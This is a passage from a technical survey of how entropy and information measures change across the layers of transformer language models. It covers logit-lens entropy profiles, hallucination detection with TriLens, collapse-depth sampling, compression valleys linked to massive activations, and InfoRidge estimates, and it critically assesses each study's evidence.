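Ali and colleagues compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a blank prompt and averaged its entropy profile over several generated tokens. Entropy started high and gradually fell in the GPT models, while in the Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell towards the end. When plotted against relative depth (the layer number divided by the total number of layers), the profiles of different-sized models from the same family lined up. The researchers suggest that a larger model goes through the same sequence of expansion and pruning in finer steps.

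On a two-dimensional map of the profiles, models grouped by family and not by size. Ali and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each profile according to the most similar labelled ones. It identified a model's family with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 98%, and which of four size ranges the model belonged to with a score of 96%. Profiles therefore vary with size too, even after the researchers stretched them all to the same length. Neither score shows that the classifier would recognise the family of a model it had not seen, because a random split of the profiles would normally put the same 12 models in both the training and the test data.

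Ali and colleagues say they do not know which features of the architecture or training produce a given entropy profile. Their main study covered only text generators that process each token with the whole network. In a preliminary test on image classifiers, entropy started high and fell mostly in the last layers. They liken this shape to that of GPT and "larger LLaMa models", which suggests that some Llama models may not start with low entropy.

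The shape of a profile also depends on how researchers compute the readout. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy in Qwen and Llama models as they solved mathematics problems. Entropy started high in both families, then fell gradually in Qwen models and sharply in the last three layers of Llama models. The Llama profiles differ from those of Ali and colleagues, probably in part because Tan and colleagues left the final normalisation out of the readout. The tasks and some of the models also differed.

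Without normalisation, entropy depends on the length of the residual-stream vector as well as its direction. If a readout gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, dividing all the logits by ten raises its entropy from 1.75 to 2.00 bits, almost the maximum, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.22 bits. Since the vector tends to get longer with depth, unnormalised readouts tend to look uncertain early and certain late even if its direction stays the same. Tan and colleagues say they omitted normalisation because it made the curves less stable and harder to interpret, but smoother curves aren't necessarily a more accurate record of the model's predictions.

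Entropy can also rise while accuracy improves. *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis* (Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in three sizes of GPT-2, using 4,626 sentences cut to 40 tokens. The top guess became more accurate with every layer. Average entropy mostly fell, but in the two larger models it rose again in the last one or two layers.

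Buonanno and colleagues suggest that the last layers may give more probability to plausible alternatives. It is also possible that the earlier readouts are overconfident, since training penalises overconfidence only in the final output. Their formula for the readout omits the final normalisation as well, so a change of scale may contribute. Whatever the cause, the rise in entropy did not make the top guesses worse. (Buonanno and colleagues call their measure conditional entropy, but it is readout entropy.)

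### Profiles of tasks and text formats

To test whether profiles also depend on the task, Ali and colleagues built 2,400 prompts from simple short stories. The model had to continue the story in a third of the prompts, count its words in another third, and identify its main idea or subject in the rest. Each instruction had two wordings and could come before or after the story. In some prompts, they shuffled the story's words to check that the classifier wasn't just picking up simple patterns in the text.

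A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the task from the entropy profiles with an AUC between 95% and 98% in six Gemma, Llama and Phi models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of a class scores higher for that class than a randomly chosen example from outside it, so 50% is chance. However, the profiles cover the tokens that the model generates, and a word count is very different text from the continuation of a story, so the classifier may be detecting the kind of output rather than a difference in how the model arrives at it.

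In a separate run with Gemma-2-2B, the classifier did much better when it used the whole entropy profile, across all layers, than when it used any one of three layers alone.

| Layers used | AUC |
|---|---|
| First | 68% |
| Middle | 79% |
| Last | 77% |
| First, middle and last | 86% |
| All | 90% |

Profiles also differ between text formats. Ali and colleagues asked two models for a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log on each of 150 topics, and the classifier identified the format with an AUC of about 98%. They repeated this test with Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

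$$H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_y p(y)^\alpha.$$

Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more weight the most probable tokens get relative to rare ones. For the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is close to 2 bits when $\alpha$ is near 0, 1.75 bits when $\alpha$ is 1, and close to 1 bit when $\alpha$ is very large. The AUC stayed between 97% and 99% with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 5, so the result doesn't depend on using Shannon's formula. Below about 0.2 or above about 20, the profiles of different texts became nearly identical.

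Entropy profiles are less informative about whether an answer is correct. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers by a Llama and a Gemma model with an AUC of only 67% to 74%.

### Skipping the layers where entropy changes most

Ali and colleagues also intervened on the models by skipping layers, which they did by setting what those layers add to the residual stream to zero. For each MMLU question, they skipped the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen layers. They tested two Llama and four Gemma 2 models, and skipped between 10% and 50% of the layers.

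In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance (25% with four options). In three of the Gemma models, skipping the largest rises did more damage than skipping the largest falls. Gemma2-2B-it, which had further training to follow instructions, showed the opposite pattern. Its base version did not, so the further training may be responsible, but Ali and colleagues leave this open.

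They conclude that expansion usually matters more than pruning, but the position of the skipped layers could explain the Llama result just as well. Entropy in Llama models starts low and then rises to a plateau, so the largest rise probably occurs in an early layer, and some early layers are indispensable whether or not they raise entropy. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing a single layer usually does little harm, but removing one of certain early layers can reduce a model's performance almost to random guessing. When Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, only deleting the first noticeably changed the model's predictions.

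Random skipping is a weak control because a single random choice rarely hits a particular layer. A better test would skip the same early layer on questions where the largest rise occurs at a different layer. Without that test, the experiment shows that the skipped layers are necessary, but not that this is because they add candidates. Skipping a layer also removes any other information it writes to the stream, at every token position.

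### Detecting wrong answers with TriLens

An entropy profile can help detect errors even if its link to the underlying computation is unclear. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) use profiles in *TriLens* to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the provided text. At every layer, they apply the logit lens to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks and to the residual stream. For the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, this gives 96 entropies. They then train a small neural network to distinguish correct from hallucinated answers using only these numbers. They caution against treating a block's readout as a prediction of the next token, because the block's output is only one contribution to the stream.

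Yang and colleagues tested three models on four question-answering benchmarks, with up to 10,000 examples from each benchmark and equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. The table shows the average AUC over the 12 model-benchmark pairs.

| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the final output, without training | 68% |
| SAPLMA, trained on the activations of selected layers | 77% |
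| ICR Probe, trained on how each layer updates the stream | 79% |
| Entropy of the residual stream at every layer | 87% |
| TriLens, with all three entropies at every layer | 91% |

TriLens scored between 81% and 94%. It beat ICR Probe in every combination and came first in all but one, where SAPLMA did slightly better. The residual stream's profile alone accounts for most of TriLens's advantage, but adding the entropies of the two blocks' outputs helped in all 12 cases. A linear classifier trained on the same numbers also beat ICR Probe every time, so the advantage does not depend on a powerful network.

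No single layer works as a general indicator of hallucination. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, the most informative layer was close to the input on two benchmarks and close to the output on the other two. The trained detector still transferred reasonably well between benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues trained it on one and tested it on another, its average AUC was 85%, compared with 74% for ICR Probe.

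These results show that TriLens detects hallucinations well on existing benchmarks. They are weaker evidence for Yang and colleagues' explanation that attention and the feed-forward blocks support different answers when a model hallucinates, because adding a direct measure of the disagreement between the two blocks' readouts barely improved the detector.

The experiments also recorded activations while the model processed an answer that was already written, and in some cases the answer and its label came from the dataset. Entropy may then be high because the text contains an answer the model would not have given. Low probability can't be the whole explanation, since a detector based on the probability of the text reached only 55% to 59% on HaluEval, one of these datasets. But the experiments do not show whether the same profiles would appear while a model was producing its own mistakes.

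### Choosing solutions by how late entropy falls

Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, use the entropy profile to improve a model's answers. They first compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) by layer 10, while in the trained version it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. Their full set of comparisons uses problems that only the trained model solved, so the choice of problems may explain part of the difference.

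Meng and colleagues define a token's collapse depth as the earliest layer at which its readout entropy is at most 0.25 nats, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely tokens. If entropy never gets that low, they use the last layer. To save time, they check only seven evenly spaced layers. The collapse depth of a whole solution $x$ with $T$ tokens is the average over its tokens, divided by the number of layers:

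$$D(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d_t}{L}.$$

In a 28-layer model, if half of a solution's tokens collapse at layer 12 and the other half at layer 20, the solution's depth is $16/28$, or 0.57.

Collapse depth alone is a poor detector of correct solutions. Meng and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose from 17% among solutions with the lowest collapse depth to 41% among those with the highest, but the AUC for detecting correct solutions was only about 60%. Choosing the solution with the highest collapse depth for each problem gave 63% accuracy, compared with 68% for choosing the most probable one.

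The effect also runs opposite to the usual pattern in TriLens, where entropy tends to stay high when an answer is wrong. TriLens scores answers to factual questions, while collapse depth averages over all the tokens of a long solution. Persistent entropy therefore doesn't consistently indicate either good or bad quality.

Meng and colleagues instead combine collapse depth with the probability $p(x)$ that the model gives to the whole solution. They sample solutions from the distribution

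$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta D(x)},$$

usually with $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=5$. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives an existing method, power sampling, which favours solutions that are probable as a whole. To sample from this distribution, the program picks a random point in the current solution and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, with better odds of keeping it if it scores higher. The program makes up to 160 such proposals for each answer.

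Collapse depth lies between 0 and 1, so it can change the logarithm of a solution's score by at most 5. With $\alpha=4$, it can offset a log-probability difference of at most $5/4=1.25$ nats. A solution that collapses later can therefore outrank another only if the other is at most about 3.5 times as probable. Meng and colleagues describe the depth term as a tiebreaker whose small effect accumulates over many proposals.

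The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark (HumanEval), and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | DeepMind500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 33.2% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Power sampling with collapse depth | 76.7% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 42.6% |
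| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 63.2% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement over the base model comes from power sampling. Adding collapse depth improved accuracy further in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by a median of about 4 percentage points. It took about 9% more time in a test on MATH500. The benchmarks have between 164 and 500 questions each, and Meng and colleagues do not report the variation between runs, so the size of any single gain is uncertain. The consistent improvement is better evidence that collapse depth helps, although the 12 results are not independent because they share models and benchmarks.

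The choice of layers at which to measure entropy clearly affected the results. Measuring entropy only at layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 gave 76.6% on MATH500, almost the same as measuring it at all seven layers. Measuring it only at layers 1 to 4 gave 72.8%, which is worse than leaving out collapse depth.

Meng and colleagues describe late collapse as extended deliberation, but the measure may depend as much on the text of a solution as on how the model processes it. Repetitive or routine passages contain many easily predicted tokens, which would lower the average collapse depth. Power sampling favours probable text, so the depth term could help simply by steering it away from such passages. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions on tokens that are equally easy to predict would help to distinguish the two explanations.

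## Entropy and information computed from the activations themselves

Measures of activation diversity use only the similarities between activations, so unlike entropy profiles, they do not depend on a decoder. Some researchers extend these measures to estimate how much information the activations contain about the answer.

### Matrix-based entropy

Estimating the Shannon entropy of vectors with thousands of entries requires estimating how likely each region of the space is, which takes far more data than anyone has. *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe, 2012) avoids this step by computing an entropy from a table of similarities.

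Take $N$ vectors and build a matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of vectors $i$ and $j$, such as their dot product. Then divide the matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result are never negative and add up to one, as probabilities do, so they have an entropy:

$$S=\sum_i \lambda_i\log_2\frac{1}{\lambda_i}.$$

With dot products, each eigenvalue is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. (The general definition uses Rényi entropy, but most work on layers uses this Shannon form.)

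Suppose there are four vectors of length one. If they are identical, every dot product is 1, and dividing the matrix of dot products by its trace makes every entry 1/4. The eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the entropy is zero. If the vectors are perpendicular to each other, only the diagonal entries are nonzero. All four eigenvalues are 1/4, so the entropy is 2 bits.

Unlike the entropy of a prediction, matrix-based entropy describes a set of vectors and involves no vocabulary. Four tokens with perpendicular vectors have the highest possible matrix-based entropy, even if the model is certain of the next token at all four positions.

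Matrix-based entropy is a separate quantity from Shannon entropy, not an estimate of it. *Information Theoretic Learning with Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2013) presents it as a new quantity that satisfies similar axioms. For example, if eight equally frequent inputs produce vectors evenly spaced around a circle, the Shannon entropy of the vectors is 3 bits. Their matrix-based entropy with dot products is only 1 bit, because the vectors spread over just two directions. With a Gaussian similarity, which falls with distance, it can be anything from almost 0 to almost 3 bits, depending on the width the researcher chooses. Binned estimates depend on bin size in much the same way.

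### Why middle layers can make better embeddings

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses dot products to measure matrix-based entropy in two ways. Prompt entropy compares the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt. Dataset entropy averages the token vectors of each prompt, then compares these averages across prompts.

They also tested each layer's output as an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text and is used to sort or compare texts by meaning. They used several kinds of model and 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

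Skean and colleagues give two reasons. The last layer may be too specialised in predicting the next token, and the middle layers may balance keeping useful information against discarding noise. As evidence for the second reason, they point to a dip in prompt entropy, called a compression valley, in the middle layers of Pythia. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training.

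The valley does not explain the advantage of middle layers very well. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, which uses recurrent updates instead of attention, had fairly flat entropy. Yet the middle layers of both models also beat their last ones. In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy was related to task performance across layers, but the measure used, distance correlation, has no sign, so it can't show whether lower entropy goes with better or worse embeddings.

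In one of their theoretical arguments, they also bound the mutual information between inputs and activations by the Shannon entropy of the activations, then replace that entropy with matrix-based entropy. The circle is a counterexample to the resulting bound when matrix-based entropy is computed from dot products, since the eight inputs share 3 bits with their vectors but the matrix-based entropy is 1 bit.

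Skean and colleagues' comparison of image models is better evidence about where valleys come from. AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch as a language model predicts text, had a valley in its middle layers, and those layers also gave the best accuracy. Accuracy rose until the last layer in four image models trained in other ways. They conclude that training a model to predict the next item produces the valley.

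Later studies disagree about whether the best embeddings lie in the valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, repeated the 32 tasks on larger text generators and found the best performance between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that scores for Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two specialised embedding models usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. On several types of task, performance dipped 40–60% of the way through, close to where entropy was lowest.

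Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether embeddings reflect meaning more than wording. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the sentence but meant something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures were most common around the middle layers, where linear probes were also worst at identifying the current token. The middle layers had therefore lost some easily readable information about wording without a matching gain in meaning. One of the embedding models showed a similar dip in performance even though its entropy stayed roughly constant, so low entropy can't be the whole cause.

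Both sets of results do show that the last layer is often not the best source of embeddings. The best layer also depends on the task. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes on multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers. When they used the logit lens to answer questions from the same benchmark, accuracy in the larger models barely changed until about halfway through the layers and then rose towards the end.

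### One long vector and the compression valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the valley to massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than usual. These mostly occur at the first token, so its vector becomes far longer than the others.

Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest share of total squared length that lies along any single direction. Along the first vector's own direction, the share is at least $M/(M+R)$, and it is higher if other vectors partly point the same way. If this share is $p$ and there are $r$ nonzero eigenvalues, the entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly:

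$$S\le h(p)+(1-p)\log_2(r-1),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. When $p$ approaches one, the entropy must approach zero.

For example, 100 perpendicular vectors of length one have a matrix-based entropy of 6.64 bits. If the first becomes 100 times longer and the other 99 stay the same, the first accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and the entropy falls to 0.14 bits.

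This is close to what happens in real models. In six models from five families, entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's vector suddenly grew. Layer-by-layer changes in entropy and in the length of that vector had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia-410M, the theoretical limit on entropy was nearly equal to the measured value throughout the middle layers. Gemma 7B reached the same imbalance by shortening the other tokens' vectors instead.

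In an intervention on Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop over several layers, and the entropy valley disappeared only when the researchers intervened at all of those layers.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the valley lies in the middle. In the Llama and Qwen models studied, one or a few early blocks add the huge values to the stream, where they remain because later blocks add comparatively little. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. More than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary triggered these values when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention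 block applies the same linear map to it on every prompt. This map steers almost any token towards the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies.

Low prompt entropy in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that a model is compressing the content of its input. The theorem shows that one long vector makes the entropy low, not that the other tokens' vectors have become more alike or lost information. These models also normalise each token's vector before every block, which removes the difference in length. In the example with 100 vectors, this would restore the entropy to 6.64 bits. Measuring entropy without the first token, or after giving all the vectors the same length, would show how much compression remains.

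### Attention sinks without massive activations

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations also cause attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. Putting it on the first token barely changes the stream, because the head retrieves almost nothing from that token. In the Llama 3 8B experiment, removing the massive activation reduced the share of heads with a sink at the first token from at least 85% to zero.

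Sun and colleagues describe how a few enormous entries in the first token's vector can lead attention heads to attend to that token. When the model normalises the vector, the remaining entries shrink to almost nothing. The normalised vector is nearly the same on every prompt, and so is the token's key. Heads can then learn queries that reliably match this key.

There are other ways to produce a sink. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed the models' normalisation.

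| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Separate function applied to each entry | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

All three changes greatly reduced massive activations, but sinks remained common and the models predicted text about as well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves report models in which sinks persisted after the valley had gone. Massive activations therefore explain the valley well but are only one possible cause of sinks. The valley is also not inevitable. Entropy falls almost to zero in a standard model, but *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes a model with narrower middle layers in which it stays well above that level.

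### InfoRidge and the peak in predictive information

Matrix-based entropy does not involve the answer, but Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues also define a form of mutual information that can. It needs one similarity matrix $A$ for the activations and another, $B$, for the answers. Multiplying them entry by entry gives a joint matrix, in which two examples are similar only if both their activations and their answers are. After normalising all three matrices, the estimate is

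$$\hat I=S(A)+S(B)-S(A\circ B).$$

*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) uses this formula in a method called InfoRidge, which estimates two quantities at each layer. Predictive information, $I(Z_\ell;Y)$, is the mutual information between the vector $Z_\ell$ at the last token position and the embedding $Y$ of the correct next token. Incremental information gain, $I(\Delta Z_\ell;Y)$, replaces $Z_\ell$ with what the layer adds to the stream, $\Delta Z_\ell=Z_\ell-Z_{\ell-1}$.

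The name of the second quantity is misleading. If a layer adds a second copy of an answer already in the stream, its addition contains full information about the answer, but the stream's total has not increased. True mutual information is also never negative, so this quantity can't show that a layer has removed information.

Chang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of GPT-2. The tasks were working out family relationships from stories, answering commonsense questions, summarising news articles, and continuing number sequences. Predictive information generally rose through the early layers, peaked before the final layer and then fell. They call the peak a generalisation ridge. In their view, the layers around it contain information that applies to new kinds of input, while the last layers increasingly memorise patterns specific to the training data.

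The number sequences allow a direct check of this claim. Each sequence increases by a fixed step and wraps around at a number called the modulus. With modulus 13 and a step of 2, for example, 9 and 11 are followed by 0. Each number is paired with a random one that the model should ignore. The model has to predict the tenth number from the first nine. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on modulus 13 and tested it on new sequences with the same modulus (in-distribution) and with other moduli (out-of-distribution). The table shows its accuracy when it stops after a given layer. The last column is calculated from the in-distribution accuracy.

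| Layer | InfoRidge estimate | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Minimum Shannon information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% | 0 |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% | 2.1 |

From layer 10 to layer 12, the estimate falls by 93% while in-distribution accuracy rises by 40 percentage points. If the estimate measured Shannon information, the model would be answering far more questions correctly from a vector with almost no information about the answers.

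### A lower bound from accuracy

Fano's inequality makes the contradiction exact. Suppose someone knows the model's guess and wants to find the true answer. They first need to know whether the guess is right, which takes $h(e)$ on average if the error rate is $e$. If it is wrong, they need to know which of the other $K-1$ answers is correct, which takes at most $\ln(K-1)$. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most

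$$H(Y\mid Z)\le h(e)+e\ln(K-1),$$

in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

With modulus 13, there are 13 equally likely answers, so the original uncertainty is $\ln 13\approx2.56$ nats. At layer 12 the error rate is 0.068, which gives

$$I(Z;Y)\ge 2.56-h(0.068)-0.068\ln 12\approx 2.1\text{ nats}.$$

The InfoRidge estimate is less than a hundredth of this minimum. It is also too low at layer 10, where the accuracy requires at least 0.7 nats. Pooling the two test sets wouldn't remove the conflict, because overall accuracy also rises between these layers, from 55% to 72%.

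The estimator's similarity function could produce such a fall. Chang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and use a Gaussian similarity of width 1, so perpendicular vectors still have a similarity of 0.37. Suppose there are 13 equally frequent answers with mutually perpendicular embeddings, and each answer always produces its own distinct activation. The activation then identifies the answer perfectly, but the estimate still depends on the angle between activations for different answers.

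| Cosine between activations for different answers | InfoRidge estimate (nats) | Shannon information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 2.56 |

If the vectors all gain a large shared component, the estimate falls towards zero, even though a decoder could subtract that component and recover every answer. Measuring the cosines at layers 10 and 12 would show whether this happened in GPT-2 Small. Chang and colleagues tried two other similarity functions and saw the same trend, but both also give higher scores to vectors that share a large component.

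### Specialisation in the last layers

The accuracy figures still support a weaker version of the claim. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 57% at layer 10 to 50% at layer 12, so the last two layers helped with the familiar modulus but slightly hurt performance on the others.

It is less clear whether this is memorisation. Modulus 13 allows only 156 combinations of starting number and step, so the 10,000 training examples contain each one about 64 times on average. Only the random numbers in the test sequences are likely to be new. A model could do well by memorising all 156 combinations or by learning to wrap around at 13.

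The second possibility fits layers 10 to 12 fairly well. For any modulus, adding the step to the ninth number gives the right answer for the half of all sequences that do not wrap around at the last step. At layer 10, accuracy was slightly above half on both test sets. The last two layers may then apply the wrap-around at 13, which would be wrong for other moduli. Neither possibility explains why layers 8 and 9 did so much better on unfamiliar moduli than on modulus 13, though decoder mismatch might.

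A second experiment is better evidence of specialisation because it changes the network and doesn't use the mutual information estimate. Chang and colleagues froze the fine-tuned models' weights and multiplied each layer's addition to the stream by an adjustable number, initially 1. They trained only these numbers, on either familiar data or a different kind of data. Training on familiar data gave the last layers relatively more weight, and training on different data gave them less. The table shows accuracy before and after training on the different data.

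| Model | Familiar data | Different data | Accuracy on different data | Accuracy on familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Modulus 13 | Other moduli | 39% → 65% | 100% → 72% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Short family stories | Longer family stories | 29% → 33% | 96% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Commonsense questions | Family stories | 4% → 15% | 98% → 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense questions | Family stories | 0% → 21% | 95% → 68% |

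The result for GPT-2 Small is the most convincing, because its two kinds of data have the same format. GPT-2 Medium's gain is about the size of the variation between runs. For Qwen and Llama, the commonsense questions require a letter from A to E and the family stories require a word such as "grandmother", so giving the last layers less weight may simply have made these models less likely to answer with a letter. The experiment shows that the last layers' contributions suit the training data better than other data, but not that the middle layers contain more information about the answer.

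### Information shared by successive layers

Mutual information can also compare one layer with the next, without reference to the answer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's residual stream vector before every attention and feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For each of the vector's 4,096 entries, they then measured the mutual information between its value at one point and its value at the next.

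Correlations were already above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth, but mutual information fell sharply in the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model spreads information over more dimensions and replaces complex nonlinear relationships with simpler linear ones. This is possible because correlation measures only linear relationships, while mutual information measures all kinds. But if the values were jointly normal, the mutual information would be $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$, which rises from 0.51 nats at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.96 nats at 0.99. The early layers would therefore need strong nonlinear relationships for the true mutual information to fall.

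The estimation method offers another explanation. Fernando and Guitchounts fit a smooth probability density $p(x,y)$ to the pairs of values and compute

$$\sum p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

For continuous values, each term should also be multiplied by the area it represents. Without this factor, the result depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling both values divides the density by four, so a sum over the same number of points falls to a quarter, although the true mutual information stays the same. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow with depth, and Fernando and Guitchounts note that mutual information fell as the activations grew.

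Even a perfect estimate for each entry would not show how much information the whole vector keeps. Suppose a layer swaps two independent entries and changes nothing else. Each of the two then shares no information with its previous value, but the vector has lost no information.

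## Theories in which each layer performs a step of inference

Some researchers start from a known procedure that improves an answer step by step, and argue that each layer of a network performs one step of it. This approach tries to explain why a network would compute its activations in a particular order, whereas entropy and mutual information only describe a layer's activations.

A proof that a transformer with suitable weights would carry out the inference procedure such a theory describes shows that the architecture can implement it. Showing that training produces such weights requires measurements on trained networks. Many papers offer only the proof but draw conclusions that depend on those measurements.

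### Small corrections that lower the loss

Residual networks are image classifiers in which each block adds its output to a running total, as transformer layers do. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, proposed that each block makes a small correction in a direction that lowers the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results when the final classifier reads the vector $h$ directly, and let block $j$ add $F_j(h_j)$ to its input $h_j$. If the additions are small, a first-order expansion gives

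$$\mathcal{L}(h_L)\approx\mathcal{L}(h_i)+\sum_{j=i}^{L-1}F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a block lowers the loss if its addition has a negative dot product with the gradient. For example, if the gradient has length 2, the addition has length 0.5 and the cosine between them is −0.1, the loss falls by about 0.1. Training lowers the loss at the last layer, which encourages the sum of these dot products across blocks to be negative. Individual dot products can still be positive, because one block could raise the loss in a way that lets later blocks lower it by more.

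Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore measured the cosine in four residual networks trained on small photographs. The average was negative for every block, most clearly for the later ones. The early blocks fitted the theory less well. In two of the networks, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as the one it received, so the expansion is inaccurate there, and removing that block ruined the predictions. The researchers concluded that early blocks build new features and later blocks refine them.

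If the later blocks all perform the same kind of step, a network should be able to repeat one of them. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 more times. The activations exploded, so the researchers scaled down the block's output. Accuracy on about 51 borderline test images then rose from 43% to 53%, but the loss on the whole test set got worse. They also trained networks whose later blocks shared weights. With separate normalisation for each step, the shared version had an error rate of 6.6%. An ordinary network with three times as many parameters had an error rate of 6.1%, and a shallower one with about as many parameters as the shared version had 7.0%. The later blocks are therefore similar enough to share most of their weights with only a small increase in error, but they are not interchangeable.

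Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine test on the language model Pythia-6.9B, where $\mathcal{L}(h)$ corresponds to the cross-entropy of the logit lens. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far larger than chance would produce. They treated all the vectors in a text as one vector of 8.4 million numbers, and random vectors of that size rarely have a cosine below −0.0006.

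A cosine of −0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. To first order, the other 99.75% has no effect on the logit-lens loss, but later layers may depend on it, for example if it moves information between positions. The experiment shows that layers tend to improve the readout, but that lowering the logit-lens loss accounts for very little of what they add to the stream.

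Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, divides updates differently. Yoo fitted a simple map that predicts a token's vector at the next layer from its current one, without access to other positions. The predicted change pointed in almost the same direction as the true one. Yoo then replaced the true vector with the prediction and ran the remaining layers. In four Pythia models, the output changed more where the fit was worse, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. Yoo concludes that most of an update re-expresses the token's existing content and that the important computation is in the remainder. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a larger error in any part of the vector would usually disturb the output more.

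The loss also does not always fall steadily from layer to layer. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, trained a 24-layer RoBERTa model to classify film reviews and measured the loss at each layer. The loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19. Decoder mismatch may explain part of this pattern.

They then trained a second model under the constraint that each layer must reduce the average loss by a set fraction $\alpha$:

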